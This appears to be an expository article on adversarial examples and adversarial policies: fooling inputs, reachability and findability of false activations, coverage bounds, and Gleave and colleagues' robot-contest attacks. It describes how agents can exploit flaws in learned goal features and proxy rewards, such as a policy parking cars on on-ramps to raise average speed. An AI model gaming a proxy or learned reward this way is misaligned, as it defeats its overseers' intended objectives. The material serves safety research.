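# Whether environment dynamics keep agents away from states that fool learned networks

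## Fooling a network by editing its input and by acting in the world

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which training tunes until the function gives good answers on a set of examples. Neural networks label photographs, play board games and control robots. Many studies have shown that someone who can set the exact numbers that enter a network can usually find an input that produces a confident and badly wrong answer, even when the network does very well on ordinary inputs.

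Most agents cannot edit a network's input directly. A robot, a driver or a Go player can influence what a network receives next only by acting, and the rules of the environment limit what those actions can achieve. Whether those rules keep agents away from the states that fool learned networks depends partly on how the terms are defined and partly on what experiments show.

### Features and false activations

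A feature is a quantity that a trained network computes from its input. A feature's activation is its value on a given input. Features include the network's final output, such as the estimated probability that a photograph shows a motorcycle, and the many intermediate values used to compute it. Some intermediate values track something a person can name. For example, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reports one in a network for reading handwritten digits that was highest for digits with a round stroke at the bottom.

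Training makes a feature track a property of the training examples, but does little to ensure that it does so on other inputs. A false activation is a high value of a feature in a state that lacks the property the feature tracked in training. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced many false activations in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). They took a network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, started from random pixels, made random changes, and kept the images that raised the network's score for some category. For 45 categories, this produced images that looked like television static but that the network labelled as a familiar object with at least 99% confidence. A second version of the search, which favoured regular patterns, reached high confidence in most categories. Its images often contained part of the real object. For example, the image labelled as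 a baseball had red stitching on a white background. An image could score highly with only the details that distinguish baseballs from the other 999 categories, even if the rest of the ball was missing.

### Adversarial examples in image classifiers

The best-known fooling inputs look normal. Szegedy and colleagues introduced them in 2013 and called them adversarial examples. They took a correctly classified image x and a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change r that made the network give x + r that label. This worked on every network and image they tried, with changes a person can hardly detect. For example, they got a network to label a set of quite different photographs "ostrich". Many researchers now also use the term for any input designed to make a network err.

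Random noise fools a network less effectively than changes found by search. Szegedy and colleagues reduced a network's accuracy on handwritten digits to zero with designed changes. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits barely readable, but the network still classified roughly half of them correctly.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used simple arithmetic to explain why tiny input changes can fool a network. Suppose a feature is a weighted sum of n inputs. If each input changes by a tiny amount ε, upward where its weight is positive and downward where its weight is negative, every change increases the sum. The total increase is ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. With 10,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.1 and a change of 0.01 per input, the sum rises by 10. Random changes of the same size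 would mostly cancel out. Real networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like weighted sums for the same method to work, and used it to develop a quick attack called the fast gradient sign method.

Goodfellow and colleagues also disagreed with the earlier paper by Szegedy and colleagues, which had pictured fooling inputs as pockets of extremely low probability, scattered so finely that one sits near almost every ordinary image. They found broad, continuous regions instead. When they fed 10,000 images of pure random noise to a digit-reading network, it assigned a probability above one half to some digit in 98% of cases. On this view, most possible inputs fool the network. They compared such a network to a "Potemkin village" because it happens to work on the thin slice of inputs that the world ordinarily supplies.

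Both accounts imply that ordinary data rarely contain inputs that fool a network, which is grounds for some optimism. But nobody has steered ordinary data, whereas an agent influences its next inputs by choosing its actions.

In *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, Yan and Yin (2025) review a decade of attempts to protect deep networks from small changes to their input, and still describe the networks as vulnerable. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) examines the effect of such changes on convolutional networks, the type most common in image recognition.

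### An agent in a maze

Reinforcement learning trains agents by trial and error. Its terms are easiest to learn from an example, such as the simulated mouse that looks for cheese in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023).

The state is the complete situation at one moment, which here means the positions of the walls, the cheese and the mouse. The observation is what the agent receives about the state, here a picture of the maze. An action is a step in some direction. The policy is the rule for choosing actions based on observations, here a network with 3.5 million weights. In training, the agent earned a numerical reward for reaching the cheese, and the training procedure adjusted the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The environment dynamics are the rules that determine which states can follow a given state and action.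 A step into an open square moves the mouse, a step into a wall does nothing, and the cheese stays where it is.

Mini and colleagues found 128 grids of intermediate values about halfway through the network, each 16 squares by 16. Eleven of the grids had high values at the place corresponding to the cheese. To check that these grids steered the mouse, the researchers replaced their values with values recorded in other mazes. The mouse's most likely move at a key junction changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, and in 11% when it was in the same place. They then set a single value in one grid, out of 32,768 across all the grids, to a high number, and the mouse often walked to the corresponding spot and ignored the real cheese.

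That is a false activation that affects behaviour, although the researchers produced it by changing values inside the network, which the mouse cannot do. The later argument concerns goal features, which are learned features whose activation an agent's behaviour tends to increase. The cheese grids come close to this, but the mouse heads for the place they mark and does not obviously act to make their values larger. The grids are also not the only influence on where it goes. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the source of this maze, reports that agents trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner even after the cheese had moved. Mini and colleagues saw their mouse go to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. Real agents may well have several goal features, each of which partly controls behaviour.

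### Editing what an agent observes

The first attacks on such agents used the same method as attacks on image classifiers. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, altered the screen images of agents playing four Atari games before the images reached the policy. This is input editing, which changes the numbers a network receives without going through the environment. With pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1, changes of at most 0.001 per pixel cut the agent's score by half or more in many cases. Kos (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, found that designed changes were about ten times as effective as random noise.

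Both attacks that Huang and colleagues illustrate on Pong require editing the agent's input directly. In one, the change is so small that it disappears when the image is stored with the usual 256 brightness levels, so an ordinary screen image could not contain it. In the other, the altered image contains a "fake" ball below the real one, and the agent loses the point. Pong has only one ball, so no sequence of moves by either player could produce that image.

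### The hopeful claim

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, illustrate the contrast with self-driving cars. A pedestrian can change a car's camera image by moving, but only in physically realistic ways, and cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. Similarly, a trader in a financial market can place orders that appear in other people's data feeds but cannot change the orders of third parties. Gleave also told the podcast host Daniel Filan that anyone with enough control over a robot to add arbitrary noise to its sensors has much easier ways to break it.

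An agent that can only act receives, and can cause others to receive, only the observations that the environment dynamics produce. These are a tiny part of all possible inputs, which is the basis for the hopeful claim that most fooling inputs may never occur, whatever the agent does. In the maze, someone who edits the picture can set every pixel at will. But if the walls and the cheese stay in place, a maze of 25 by 25 squares allows at most 625 different pictures, one for each square where the mouse might stand.

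It seems hard to dispute that the dynamics rule out most fooling inputs. But even if they ruled out nearly all of them, an agent that looks for fooling inputs would need only one of the rest. In the maze, one could check all 625 pictures to see whether any fooling inputs remain, but almost no environment of practical interest is small enough for that.

A version of the claim has been tested in computer vision. For *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) printed altered pictures of stop signs and photographed them from two distances, as an approaching car's camera might. At half a metre, one kind of alteration cut a detector's success rate from 65% to 29%. At a metre and a half it made almost no difference, 27% against 28%. The researchers wrote that adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact" if nobody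 could design patterns that work under most viewing conditions. But with a second network and a coarser alteration, the attack grew stronger with distance, and the network recognised 7% of altered signs compared with 30% of unaltered ones.

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a search for patterns that fool a network on average over a range of viewpoints. Solid objects made with this method fooled classifiers from many angles. Camera movement had protected the network against patterns designed without considering it, but much of that protection disappeared once the search took the movement into account. Still, manufacturing any surface pattern one wants is fairly close to editing pixels, so these results leave open how well an agent could fool a network through its ordinary actions alone.

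If an agent's goal is a learned feature, it matters a good deal whether the agent can reach states that fool that feature. Suppose the mouse had a goal feature that tracked cheese, and could push blocks around the maze as well as walk. If some arrangement of blocks raised the feature higher than any cheese did, behaviour that tends to raise the feature would tend towards building that arrangement, and a more capable mouse would get there sooner. If the mouse could not build any such arrangement, the flaw in the feature would do no harm, even if a researcher could easily expose it by editing pixels. By contrast, a classifier that only sorts photographs comes across its errors by accident. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) makes the related point that one system is more likely to exploit errors in another when it has an incentive to, for instance because the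 second system supplies the score on which the first one trains.

### Games as a test

Researchers can study this experimentally using contests between two agents, because they can train one agent explicitly to make the other's network fail. The usual formal setting is the two-player Markov game, which has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a reward for each player, and a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state from the current state and both players' actions. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Gleave and colleagues fix the policy of one player, the victim, so its responses become part of the environment dynamics that the other player faces. The other player learns an adversarial policy, which is trained to make that particular victim fail through the adversary's ordinary actions in the shared environment.

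The contests are between simulated robots, and each robot's observation includes the positions of its opponent's joints. Filan asked whether moving one's joints was therefore much different from editing the victim's input. Gleave replied that the simulator limits the attacker's options, since limbs cannot pass through each other, joints have a limited range, and a goalkeeper that leaves its area loses. Despite these limits, adversarial policies beat many of the victims. The victims had learned by self-play, that is, by playing against current or past copies of themselves, and so much practice against opponents might be expected to make them hard to fool.

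The other main test is Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture stones by surrounding them. At the end, each player scores the points they occupy or surround. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, a program that learns by playing against itself, starting from random moves. The main outputs of its network are a policy head, which suggests promising moves, and a value head, which estimates the chance of winning from the current position. Before each move, the program runs a tree search that explores possible continuations one position at a time. The search favours moves that have led to high estimates so far, and moves that the policy head recommends but it has seldom tried. The number of positions it examines is called its number of visits. Training teaches the policy head to imitate the outcome of the search and the value head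 to predict who won. The value head is thus a learned feature that tracks a real property, and the program picks moves largely because they lead to positions where that feature is high.

The difference between editing an input and acting in the world also appears in Go. Other researchers had made KataGo play badly at fewer than 50 visits by adding two stones to the board. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) objected in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that the resulting input was unrealistic, because the move history implied that KataGo had just played a seemingly poor move. An attacker who can dictate the opponent's moves could also simply make it resign. Their own adversaries could only place stones or pass, like any other player, and won most of their games.

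## Reachable, controllable and findable errors

Whether environment dynamics protect an agent depends on which states fool its feature and on how the agent could get into them. Let s be a state, o(s) the observation the agent receives there, and f(o(s)) the value of the feature. Choose a threshold τ above which the feature counts as high. The set of false activations is

F = {s : f(o(s)) ≥ τ and the property is absent in s}.

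For a mouse with a goal feature that tracks cheese, F contains every maze arrangement that pushes the feature above τ with no cheese nearby. A sensible τ is the value that real cheese produces, because above that level the arrangement attracts the mouse at least as strongly as real cheese does.

### Three conditions

An agent can exploit F only if three conditions hold together:

- F is reachable: some sequence of available actions leads into it with non-zero probability.
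- F is controllable: some policy enters it with high probability.
- F is findable: training or planning discovers such a policy at an affordable cost.

The dynamics protect the agent if any one of these conditions fails. The agent may still occasionally enter F by chance, but it cannot do so regularly.

Agents cannot reach errors that only input editing can produce, so these errors should matter little in practice. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) offers some evidence for this from learned rewards, which are networks trained to score behaviour. An earlier method compared these rewards partly on transitions that the dynamics make impossible, where the scores are unreliable. A measure that kept to realistic transitions better predicted how well policies trained on the rewards would perform.

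Reachable states can still be out of an agent's control. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) give a toy environment with five states and two actions. No action ever leads to one of the states, and even the best policy reaches another only once in a million attempts. Jin and colleagues ignore such states when they look for good policies, because such rare visits barely change the average reward. This reasoning relies on their assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1. An estimated chance of winning has the same limits, but many intermediate values in a network have no such cap. If a feature reached two million in a state that the agent enters once in a million attempts, trying for that state would add two to the feature's average value, which might justify the attempt.

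Whether an error is findable depends not only on the dynamics but also on how the feature changes along the way, the search method and the budget. This kind of protection can therefore weaken as computing gets cheaper.

### Six moves to a false activation

*The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) uses an environment that works like a combination lock. At each step, one correct action lets the agent continue, and any other sends it permanently to a dead end. If a chance of random failure is added to such an environment, an error can meet some of the three conditions without meeting the others.

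Suppose a state in F lies six correct moves away. At each step, one of the agent's ten options is correct, and even after a correct move the episode has a 10% chance of failing. A policy that picks at random completes one step with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and all six with probability 0.09⁶, or about 5 × 10⁻⁷. A policy aimed at F always picks correctly, so it completes all six with probability 0.9⁶, or about 0.53.

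| Policy | Chance of passing each step | Chance of reaching F | Average episodes per arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 0.09 | about 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ | about 1.9 million |
| Picks correctly half the time | 0.45 | about 0.008 | about 120 |
| Always picks correctly | 0.9 | about 0.53 | about 2 |

The state is both reachable and controllable, since the targeted policy reaches it in more than half of its episodes, a million times as often as the random policy does. Someone who tested the agent by watching 100,000 episodes of the random policy would have about a 95% chance of never seeing the false activation.

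Whether it is findable depends mostly on the feature's values along the path. If the feature rises with each correct move, the agent can solve the lock one move at a time, repeating the moves it knows and guessing the next. Finding move k then takes 10/0.9ᵏ episodes on average, and finding all six takes about 88. If the feature rises only at the end, a correct first move looks no different from a wrong one, and random search needs about two million episodes.

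Two million episodes may still be feasible, since a simulator that runs a thousand episodes per second can run them in about half an hour. If the path took twelve moves instead of six, the same simulator would need more than a century, although a policy given the moves would still reach the error 28% of the time. Lengthening the path therefore adds much more to the difficulty of finding an error than to the difficulty of controlling it.

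### How hard is the search?

The two-million figure assumes a blind search. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves that sometimes no algorithm can do better. With A actions and T steps there are Aᵀ possible sequences, and if only one earns a reward, any learning algorithm may have to try about half of them for an even chance of finding it. For ten actions and six steps, that is half a million episodes.

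They also found that practical environments are often much easier. They worked out every state and transition of 155 deterministic environments, mostly Atari games and levels from other game collections. In about two thirds of these, an agent plays perfectly if it always takes the action that would have the best average outcome if all later actions were random. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of the 104 environments with this property, and in only 15 of the 51 without it. So in many games, even random play gives hints about where reward lies. If it gives similar hints about false activations, ordinary training could find them too.

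The lock technically also has this property, since only a correct first move leaves any chance of success. But that chance is about one in 190,000 under random play, so an agent would need a very large number of trials to notice it. Laidlaw and colleagues' proposed measure of difficulty, the effective horizon, therefore combines the number of steps an agent must plan ahead with the number of random trials it needs to judge where each plan leads.

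An agent can also search without using the feature as a guide. Jin and colleagues describe an algorithm that tries to visit every state it can reach with reasonable probability before it has a reward to pursue. The number of episodes it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of states, rather than exponentially with the length of the path. In the lock, an agent that treats each new position as a small success would need about 88 episodes, the same as if the feature had risen at every step. This works only where the states are few enough to visit, or where the agent can tell which differences between them matter. Go, for example, has far too many positions to visit them all.

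The agent's starting policy also matters. In the table, a policy that already picks correctly half the time arrives after about 120 episodes. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study this effect for language models, which produce text piece by piece. For each response, they divide how often the best policy produces it by how often the starting model does, and take the largest ratio. They prove that this ratio sets a minimum on the number of samples that any algorithm of the kind they study must draw from the model, up to a limit that depends on how far training lets the model drift. Under further assumptions, an algorithm that explores piece by piece can need fewer samples, because the number it needs depends on the ratio for a single piece. In the lock, the ratio is a million for the whole sequence but only ten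 for one move.

### When another player can intervene

An opponent can take away the agent's control over whether it enters F. If a second player can block the agent's fourth move and always does, the agent's chance of entering F is zero however well it plays. *Widest Path Games and Maximality Inheritance in Bounded Value Iteration* (2025) deals with games of this type, in which one player maximises the probability of reaching a set of target states and the other minimises it.

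A veto protects the agent only if the other player uses it. If that player blocks nine times in ten, the targeted policy's success rate is about 5%, compared with 53% if the player never blocks. Similarly, the victim of an adversarial policy may have a legal reply that would stop the attack, but if it misjudges the situation and never plays that reply, the adversary has as much control as if the reply did not exist.

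### What the error rate in training can guarantee

Developers usually know something about how often a feature errs under the policy they trained it with. A short derivation turns this into a limit on how often the feature errs under a new policy.

Let d_train(s) be the share of its time that the training policy spends in state s, and d_new(s) the same share for the new policy. The false-activation rate of a policy is the sum of these shares over all states in F. Let C be the largest value of d_new(s) / d_train(s) over all states. By definition, d_new(s) ≤ C × d_train(s) for every state. Adding up over F gives

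false-activation rate under the new policy ≤ C × false-activation rate under the training policy.

This is the coverage bound, which holds for any network. The dynamics affect it only through the visit frequencies. If the new policy visits a state that the training policy never visited, C is infinite.

The bound is useful for modest changes in behaviour. If C is 3 and the feature is wrong in one state out of 10,000 during training, it is wrong in at most three out of 10,000 afterwards. But in the lock, C is a million when the training policy is random and the new policy heads for F. An error rate of one in 10,000 then gives an upper limit of 100, which is uninformative because a rate can never exceed 1. The error rate in the lock does rise a million-fold, so this value of C is not an overestimate.

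To guarantee a false-activation rate below 1% when C is a million, a developer would need a training rate below one in 100 million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million independent test samples with no false activations.

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the same kind of ratio for one target policy and notes that requiring it to be small for all policies is a much stronger condition. Safety may well require the stronger condition, because nobody knows in advance which policy an agent will learn.

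One remedy would be to gather training data from more varied behaviour. In *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) define an environment's coverability as the lowest C that could hold for every policy at once if someone chose the data with full knowledge of the environment. It depends on the dynamics and on the set of policies considered. A video game with a vast number of possible screens can have low coverability if a few hidden variables decide what happens next. In the lock, data split evenly between arrivals in F and dead ends would reduce C for the final states from a million to at most two.

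Collecting such data requires finding F first. Xie and colleagues also prove that low coverability lets an agent explore efficiently even if it does not know the ideal data, under an assumption about how well the agent's models can represent future reward. The environments that a developer could cover well are therefore often ones that an agent could search well. Low coverability is not protection, because it helps whichever of the two searches first.

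### Low average error can still lead to bad behaviour

The coverage bound is only an upper limit, so it doesn't show whether optimising a mostly accurate score causes harm in practice. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple model in which it does. A language model produces a good output with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε. An automated judge correctly scores good outputs as 0 but scores bad ones as γ instead of −1. The judge's mean squared error is ε(1 + γ)², which is tiny if bad outputs are rare. Training then multiplies the probability of each output by e^(β × score) and rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1, where β measures how strongly training favours high scores.

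With ε = 0.001 and γ = 1, the mean squared error is 0.004. At β = 10, training multiplies the odds of a bad output by about 22,000, so about 96% of outputs are bad. The judge is the same one that was wrong about only one output in a thousand before training. The model can produce any output directly, so it has no dynamics and is equivalent to an agent with perfect control.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call a score for an agent's behaviour in an environment a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the states and actions of some base policy. In one of their simulations, self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, and the proxy is the average speed of traffic. In normal driving, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But a policy trained to maximise average speed learned to park cars on the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic flowing freely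 while everyone behind the parked cars waited indefinitely.

They prove a guarantee that resembles the coverage bound. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and measure gains in standard deviations under that policy. The gain in true reward is then at least

(1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Here χ² is the average of d_new/d_base − 1 over the states and actions that the new policy visits, so it is large when the new policy often visits states that the base policy rarely visits. For the final states of the lock, χ² is about 530,000. Even with a correlation of 0.99, the proxy would have to improve by more than 100 standard deviations before the formula ruled out a fall in true reward.

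The transition rules can turn small differences in action into large differences in where an agent ends up. *Correlated Proxies* proves that no penalty on changes in action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement over the base policy. The proof uses an environment with a one-way exit to a state that the proxy rewards and the true reward punishes. Suppose the base policy takes the exit with a probability of 1% per step and a new policy takes it with a probability of 2%. The two policies choose the same action almost all the time. But the agent can't return through the exit, so if later steps count slightly less, the share of time spent in the bad state rises from a half to about two thirds in that part of the environment. If the agent could return, the same change in behaviour would do less damage. Similarly, in a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gives slightly less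 insulin at each step can take a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

An agent can avoid some of this harm by discounting its score where it has little data. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) describes a case where some options have very few comparisons. A policy that picks the highest fitted score keeps losing a fixed amount on average, while one that discounts the scores of poorly covered options has a loss that shrinks towards zero. But a goal feature that arises in training may not include such a discount.

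### Errors among natural inputs

Many fooling inputs look like nothing the world would produce, so a feature might make no errors if the dynamics allow only natural inputs. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) tests this idea on a problem where "natural" has an exact meaning. The data are points on two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, in 500-dimensional space. The network has to tell which sphere a point is on. Every point on either sphere is a natural input, and all points on a sphere are equally likely.

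They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors without leaving the spheres. Starting from a random point, they repeatedly took a small step in the direction that most increased the network's error and moved the result back onto the sphere. This search found points the network got wrong. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 from a random starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

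If the feature is the network's score for "outer sphere", each error on the inner sphere is a false activation in a natural state. An agent that could walk along the sphere in steps of 0.01 would typically start about 18 steps from an error, but it would have to find the right direction in 500 dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues could calculate that direction from the network's weights, although they had found no errors among 20 million random test points.

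In high-dimensional spaces, even rare errors can lie close to almost every point. Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface is close to any given equator, so a cap around one pole that covers just 1% of the surface must extend almost to the equator. Even if all the errors sit in that cap, they are near most other points. Gilmer and colleagues prove that the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where p is the network's accuracy, n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a bell curve. For n = 500, this bound is about 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and only about 0.23 at an error rate of one in ten million.

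The spheres do not show that such errors are inevitable. A simpler network whose structure suited the problem learned to separate the spheres perfectly with unlimited data, but not with a million examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) presents a different method that makes almost no errors on the same spheres, even under attack and with a modest amount of data. When Gilmer and colleagues used fewer than 100 dimensions, their search found no errors, though it may have missed some.

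Real data are also less symmetrical than a sphere. For images of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images but is at a distance of 6.59 from a typical image. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. These errors were much closer to typical images than the error rate required, which leaves room for better training to push them further away.

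## Adversarial policies in simulated robot contests

The search for errors on the spheres used the network's weights, which an ordinary agent usually cannot read. In a 2020 paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, Gleave and colleagues ran the first direct test under an ordinary agent's limits. Each of their adversaries controlled one simulated robot, could not see inside the victim's network, and learned only from winning and losing.

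### Turning two players into one

Let s be the current state of the Markov game, a the adversary's action, b the victim's action, and T(s, a, b) the probability distribution over next states. Gleave and colleagues froze the victim's policy π_v, so b is always a random draw from π_v(s). The adversary then faces an environment with these transition and reward functions:

T_α(s, a) = T(s, a, b)

R′_α(s, a, s′) = R_α(s, a, b, s′)

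Here s′ is the next state and R_α is the adversary's reward in the original game. Only a is still open to choice, so the game has become a Markov decision process, the standard one-player problem of reinforcement learning. The adversary looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

Σ γᵗ R′_α(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),

where the sum runs over the time steps t, and γ = 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less.

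Suppose a runner stumbles 20% of the time when the adversary lies in a certain posture. For the adversary, this is a fact about the environment, like gravity. If the posture leads to more wins, ordinary training will favour it, even without any information that an error in the runner's network causes the falls.

Freezing the victim is fairly realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems usually test a network and then freeze it so that further training cannot introduce new faults. It may still seem unfair, since a human player would notice a trick and adapt. Gleave told Filan that he had some sympathy for the victims. He said that if someone could erase his memory after every game of chess and keep playing him, they would probably find a way to make him do something very stupid every time.

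The adversary does not know T_α, so it has to learn by playing. Gleave and colleagues trained it with the standard algorithm PPO and gave it a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. The reward included no term for confusing the victim. Training took 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as the victims had trained for, and about eight hours on four processor cores.

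### The four contests

The victims came from Bansal and colleagues at OpenAI, who had trained them by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Besides its opponent's joint positions, each robot observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints. The contests are:

- Kick and Defend, a penalty shoot-out between two humanoid robots. The victim is the kicker. The goalkeeper wins if the ball stays out of the goal, as long as it does not leave the goal area.
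- You Shall Not Pass, in which a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The victim is the runner.
- Sumo Humans, in which two humanoids meet in a round arena and the one still standing after the other has fallen wins.
- Sumo Ants, the same contest between four-legged robots.

Gleave and colleagues' slides on the work give win rates against one victim from each humanoid contest. The table's last column shows how often the victims lost to opponents that moved at random or not at all.

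| Contest | Adversary wins | Normal opponent wins | Random or motionless opponent wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 93% | 80% | up to 30–50% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 86% | 47% | under 1% |
| Sumo Humans | 63% | 71% | under 1% |

In the first two contests, the adversary never stands up or touches the victim. It drops to the ground and twists its limbs into odd positions, and the victim then falls over or fails to kick the ball. This looks like uncoordinated flailing to a human viewer, but the victims' reactions depend on the exact movements. The runner won more than 99% of the time against opponents that moved at random.

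A sumo wrestler that falls loses at once, so the adversary could not use the same trick. Instead, it learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the arena. In 88% of games against one of the three victims, the victim fell over while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62% and 45% of games against the other two, less often than the best normal opponents did. In Sumo Ants, where the robots have fewer joints and are harder to topple, the adversaries did poorly.

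The adversaries also had the easier role in the two asymmetric contests. A goalkeeper wins if the kicker does nothing, and a blocker wins if the runner falls, so the adversary only has to make the victim malfunction. When Filan asked why the kicker was never the adversary, Gleave replied that early experiments had worked better with an adversarial goalkeeper. An adversarial kicker would have to make the goalkeeper fail and then score, and training is generally poor at finding such two-step plans.

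### Hiding the adversary from the runner

An adversary that lies on the ground might win by getting in the way. To test this, Gleave and colleagues made masked versions of the victims. They left each victim's weights unchanged but replaced its observations of the opponent's joint positions with fixed values typical of the start of a game. A masked victim therefore always observes an opponent standing in its usual starting position, wherever the real one is.

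| Opponent in You Shall Not Pass | Normal runner wins | Masked runner wins |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 52% | 22% |
| Adversary | 14% | 99% |

Masking, which hides the opponent's position from the runner, hurts the runner against a normal blocker, as expected, but raises the runner's win rate against the adversary from 14% to 99%. The adversary's policy, the bodies and the physics are the same with and without masking, and only the runner's information about its opponent differs. If the adversary had been winning by tripping or blocking the runner, hiding the adversary's position would not have helped, so it must have been winning through its effect on what the runner observes.

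The test also shows that the runner could have won throughout by running to the line as if the opponent were not there, but it did not do so. Its network did much worse with information about the opponent, whereas an ideal reasoner would never do worse with more information, because it could ignore what it did not need.

*Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports a separate team's replication of the experiments by Gleave and colleagues. The team's adversaries won 71% of games in You Shall Not Pass and 81% in Kick and Defend, and masking again raised the runner's win rate to 99%. In the other contests, however, the masked victims played badly against nearly every opponent. The team attributes this to masking the opponent's position with constant values. In those contests the victim observes that position relative to its own, so a constant value makes the opponent seem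 to move with the victim. According to the team, Gleave and colleagues had updated the relative position as the victim moved. The original paper reports a similar trend in all the contests, but the evidence that observations alone caused the victim's losses is clearest in You Shall Not Pass.

### Unusual activations inside the victims

To see how a victim's network responded to different opponents, Gleave and colleagues recorded 128 activations (intermediate values in the network) at each time step. They then fitted a density model, which estimates how probable a set of activations is, to 20,000 time steps of play against a normal opponent. The model was a mixture of 20 Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions in 128-dimensional space. It gives a high probability to activations near the center of one of these distributions and a low probability to activations far from all of them.

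The adversary produced the least probable activations, and random opponents produced only slightly more probable ones. Other normal opponents, which the model had not seen, produced activations almost as probable as new data from the original normal opponent, except in Sumo Humans, where their activations were as improbable as those from random opponents. The replication found much the same pattern.

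Gleave and colleagues also plotted the victim's internal states using t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring high-dimensional points together in a two-dimensional plot. In Kick and Defend, the points formed separate regions for the adversary, the random opponent and the normal opponent. The points for the adversary were the most spread out, so the victim's internal state varied more from one moment to the next against that opponent.

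The runner's activations were nearly as unusual against random opponents as against the adversary, yet it beat the random opponents almost every time. Unfamiliar input was apparently not enough to defeat it, and the adversary had to find the particular unfamiliar states in which the runner's policy failed. This fits the earlier comparison between random noise and designed changes to images.

The analysis shows that an adversary can use legal actions to drive a network into internal states that are rare in training, and the win rates show that the network's resulting actions are bad. The analysis does not identify which individual feature has a false activation, because the density model treats all 128 values together.

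The states were also reachable in the sense defined earlier. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) describes the adversarial observations as lying among naturally occurring data. This need not conflict with the density model, because an observation can be natural, in that the simulator's physics produces it, and still almost never occur in self-play.

### Retraining the victim

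One defence is to train the victim against its adversary. Gleave and colleagues tried this in You Shall Not Pass by training the runner for another 20 million time steps. One version played only the adversary, while another played the adversary in half its games and a normal blocker in the rest.

Both versions of the runner learned to beat the old adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. The runner that had played only the adversary forgot how to play against a normal blocker. The other kept most of its skill, though the normal blocker's win rate against it rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner may have relied on features that help against normal opponents but are easy to manipulate, so it had to give up some ordinary skill to become harder to fool.

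They then froze the retrained runners and trained new adversaries against them. The new adversaries won at least as often as the old ones had against the original runner. In the example on the slides, the new adversary won 88% of games against the retrained runner and 76% against the original, which it had never played.

The new adversaries, however, lay flat on the ground and tripped the runner, whereas the first adversary had made it fall without touching it. Tripping is a fairly ordinary way to stop an opponent, and a runner might fall over an obstacle that its network represents correctly. The second round of attacks is therefore good evidence that the retrained runner was still easy to beat, but weaker evidence that its observations still fooled it. Gleave takes the change of tactics as a sign that the retrained runner was meaningfully more robust, but allows that it may have other undiscovered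 faults.

### Why self-play left these errors in place

Ideally, self-play in a zero-sum game would end in a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies such that neither player can do better by changing only its own. No adversary can do better against a victim playing such a policy than the equilibrium opponent does. The jump in the blocker's win rate from 47% to 86% shows that the runner and its usual opponent had not reached an equilibrium.

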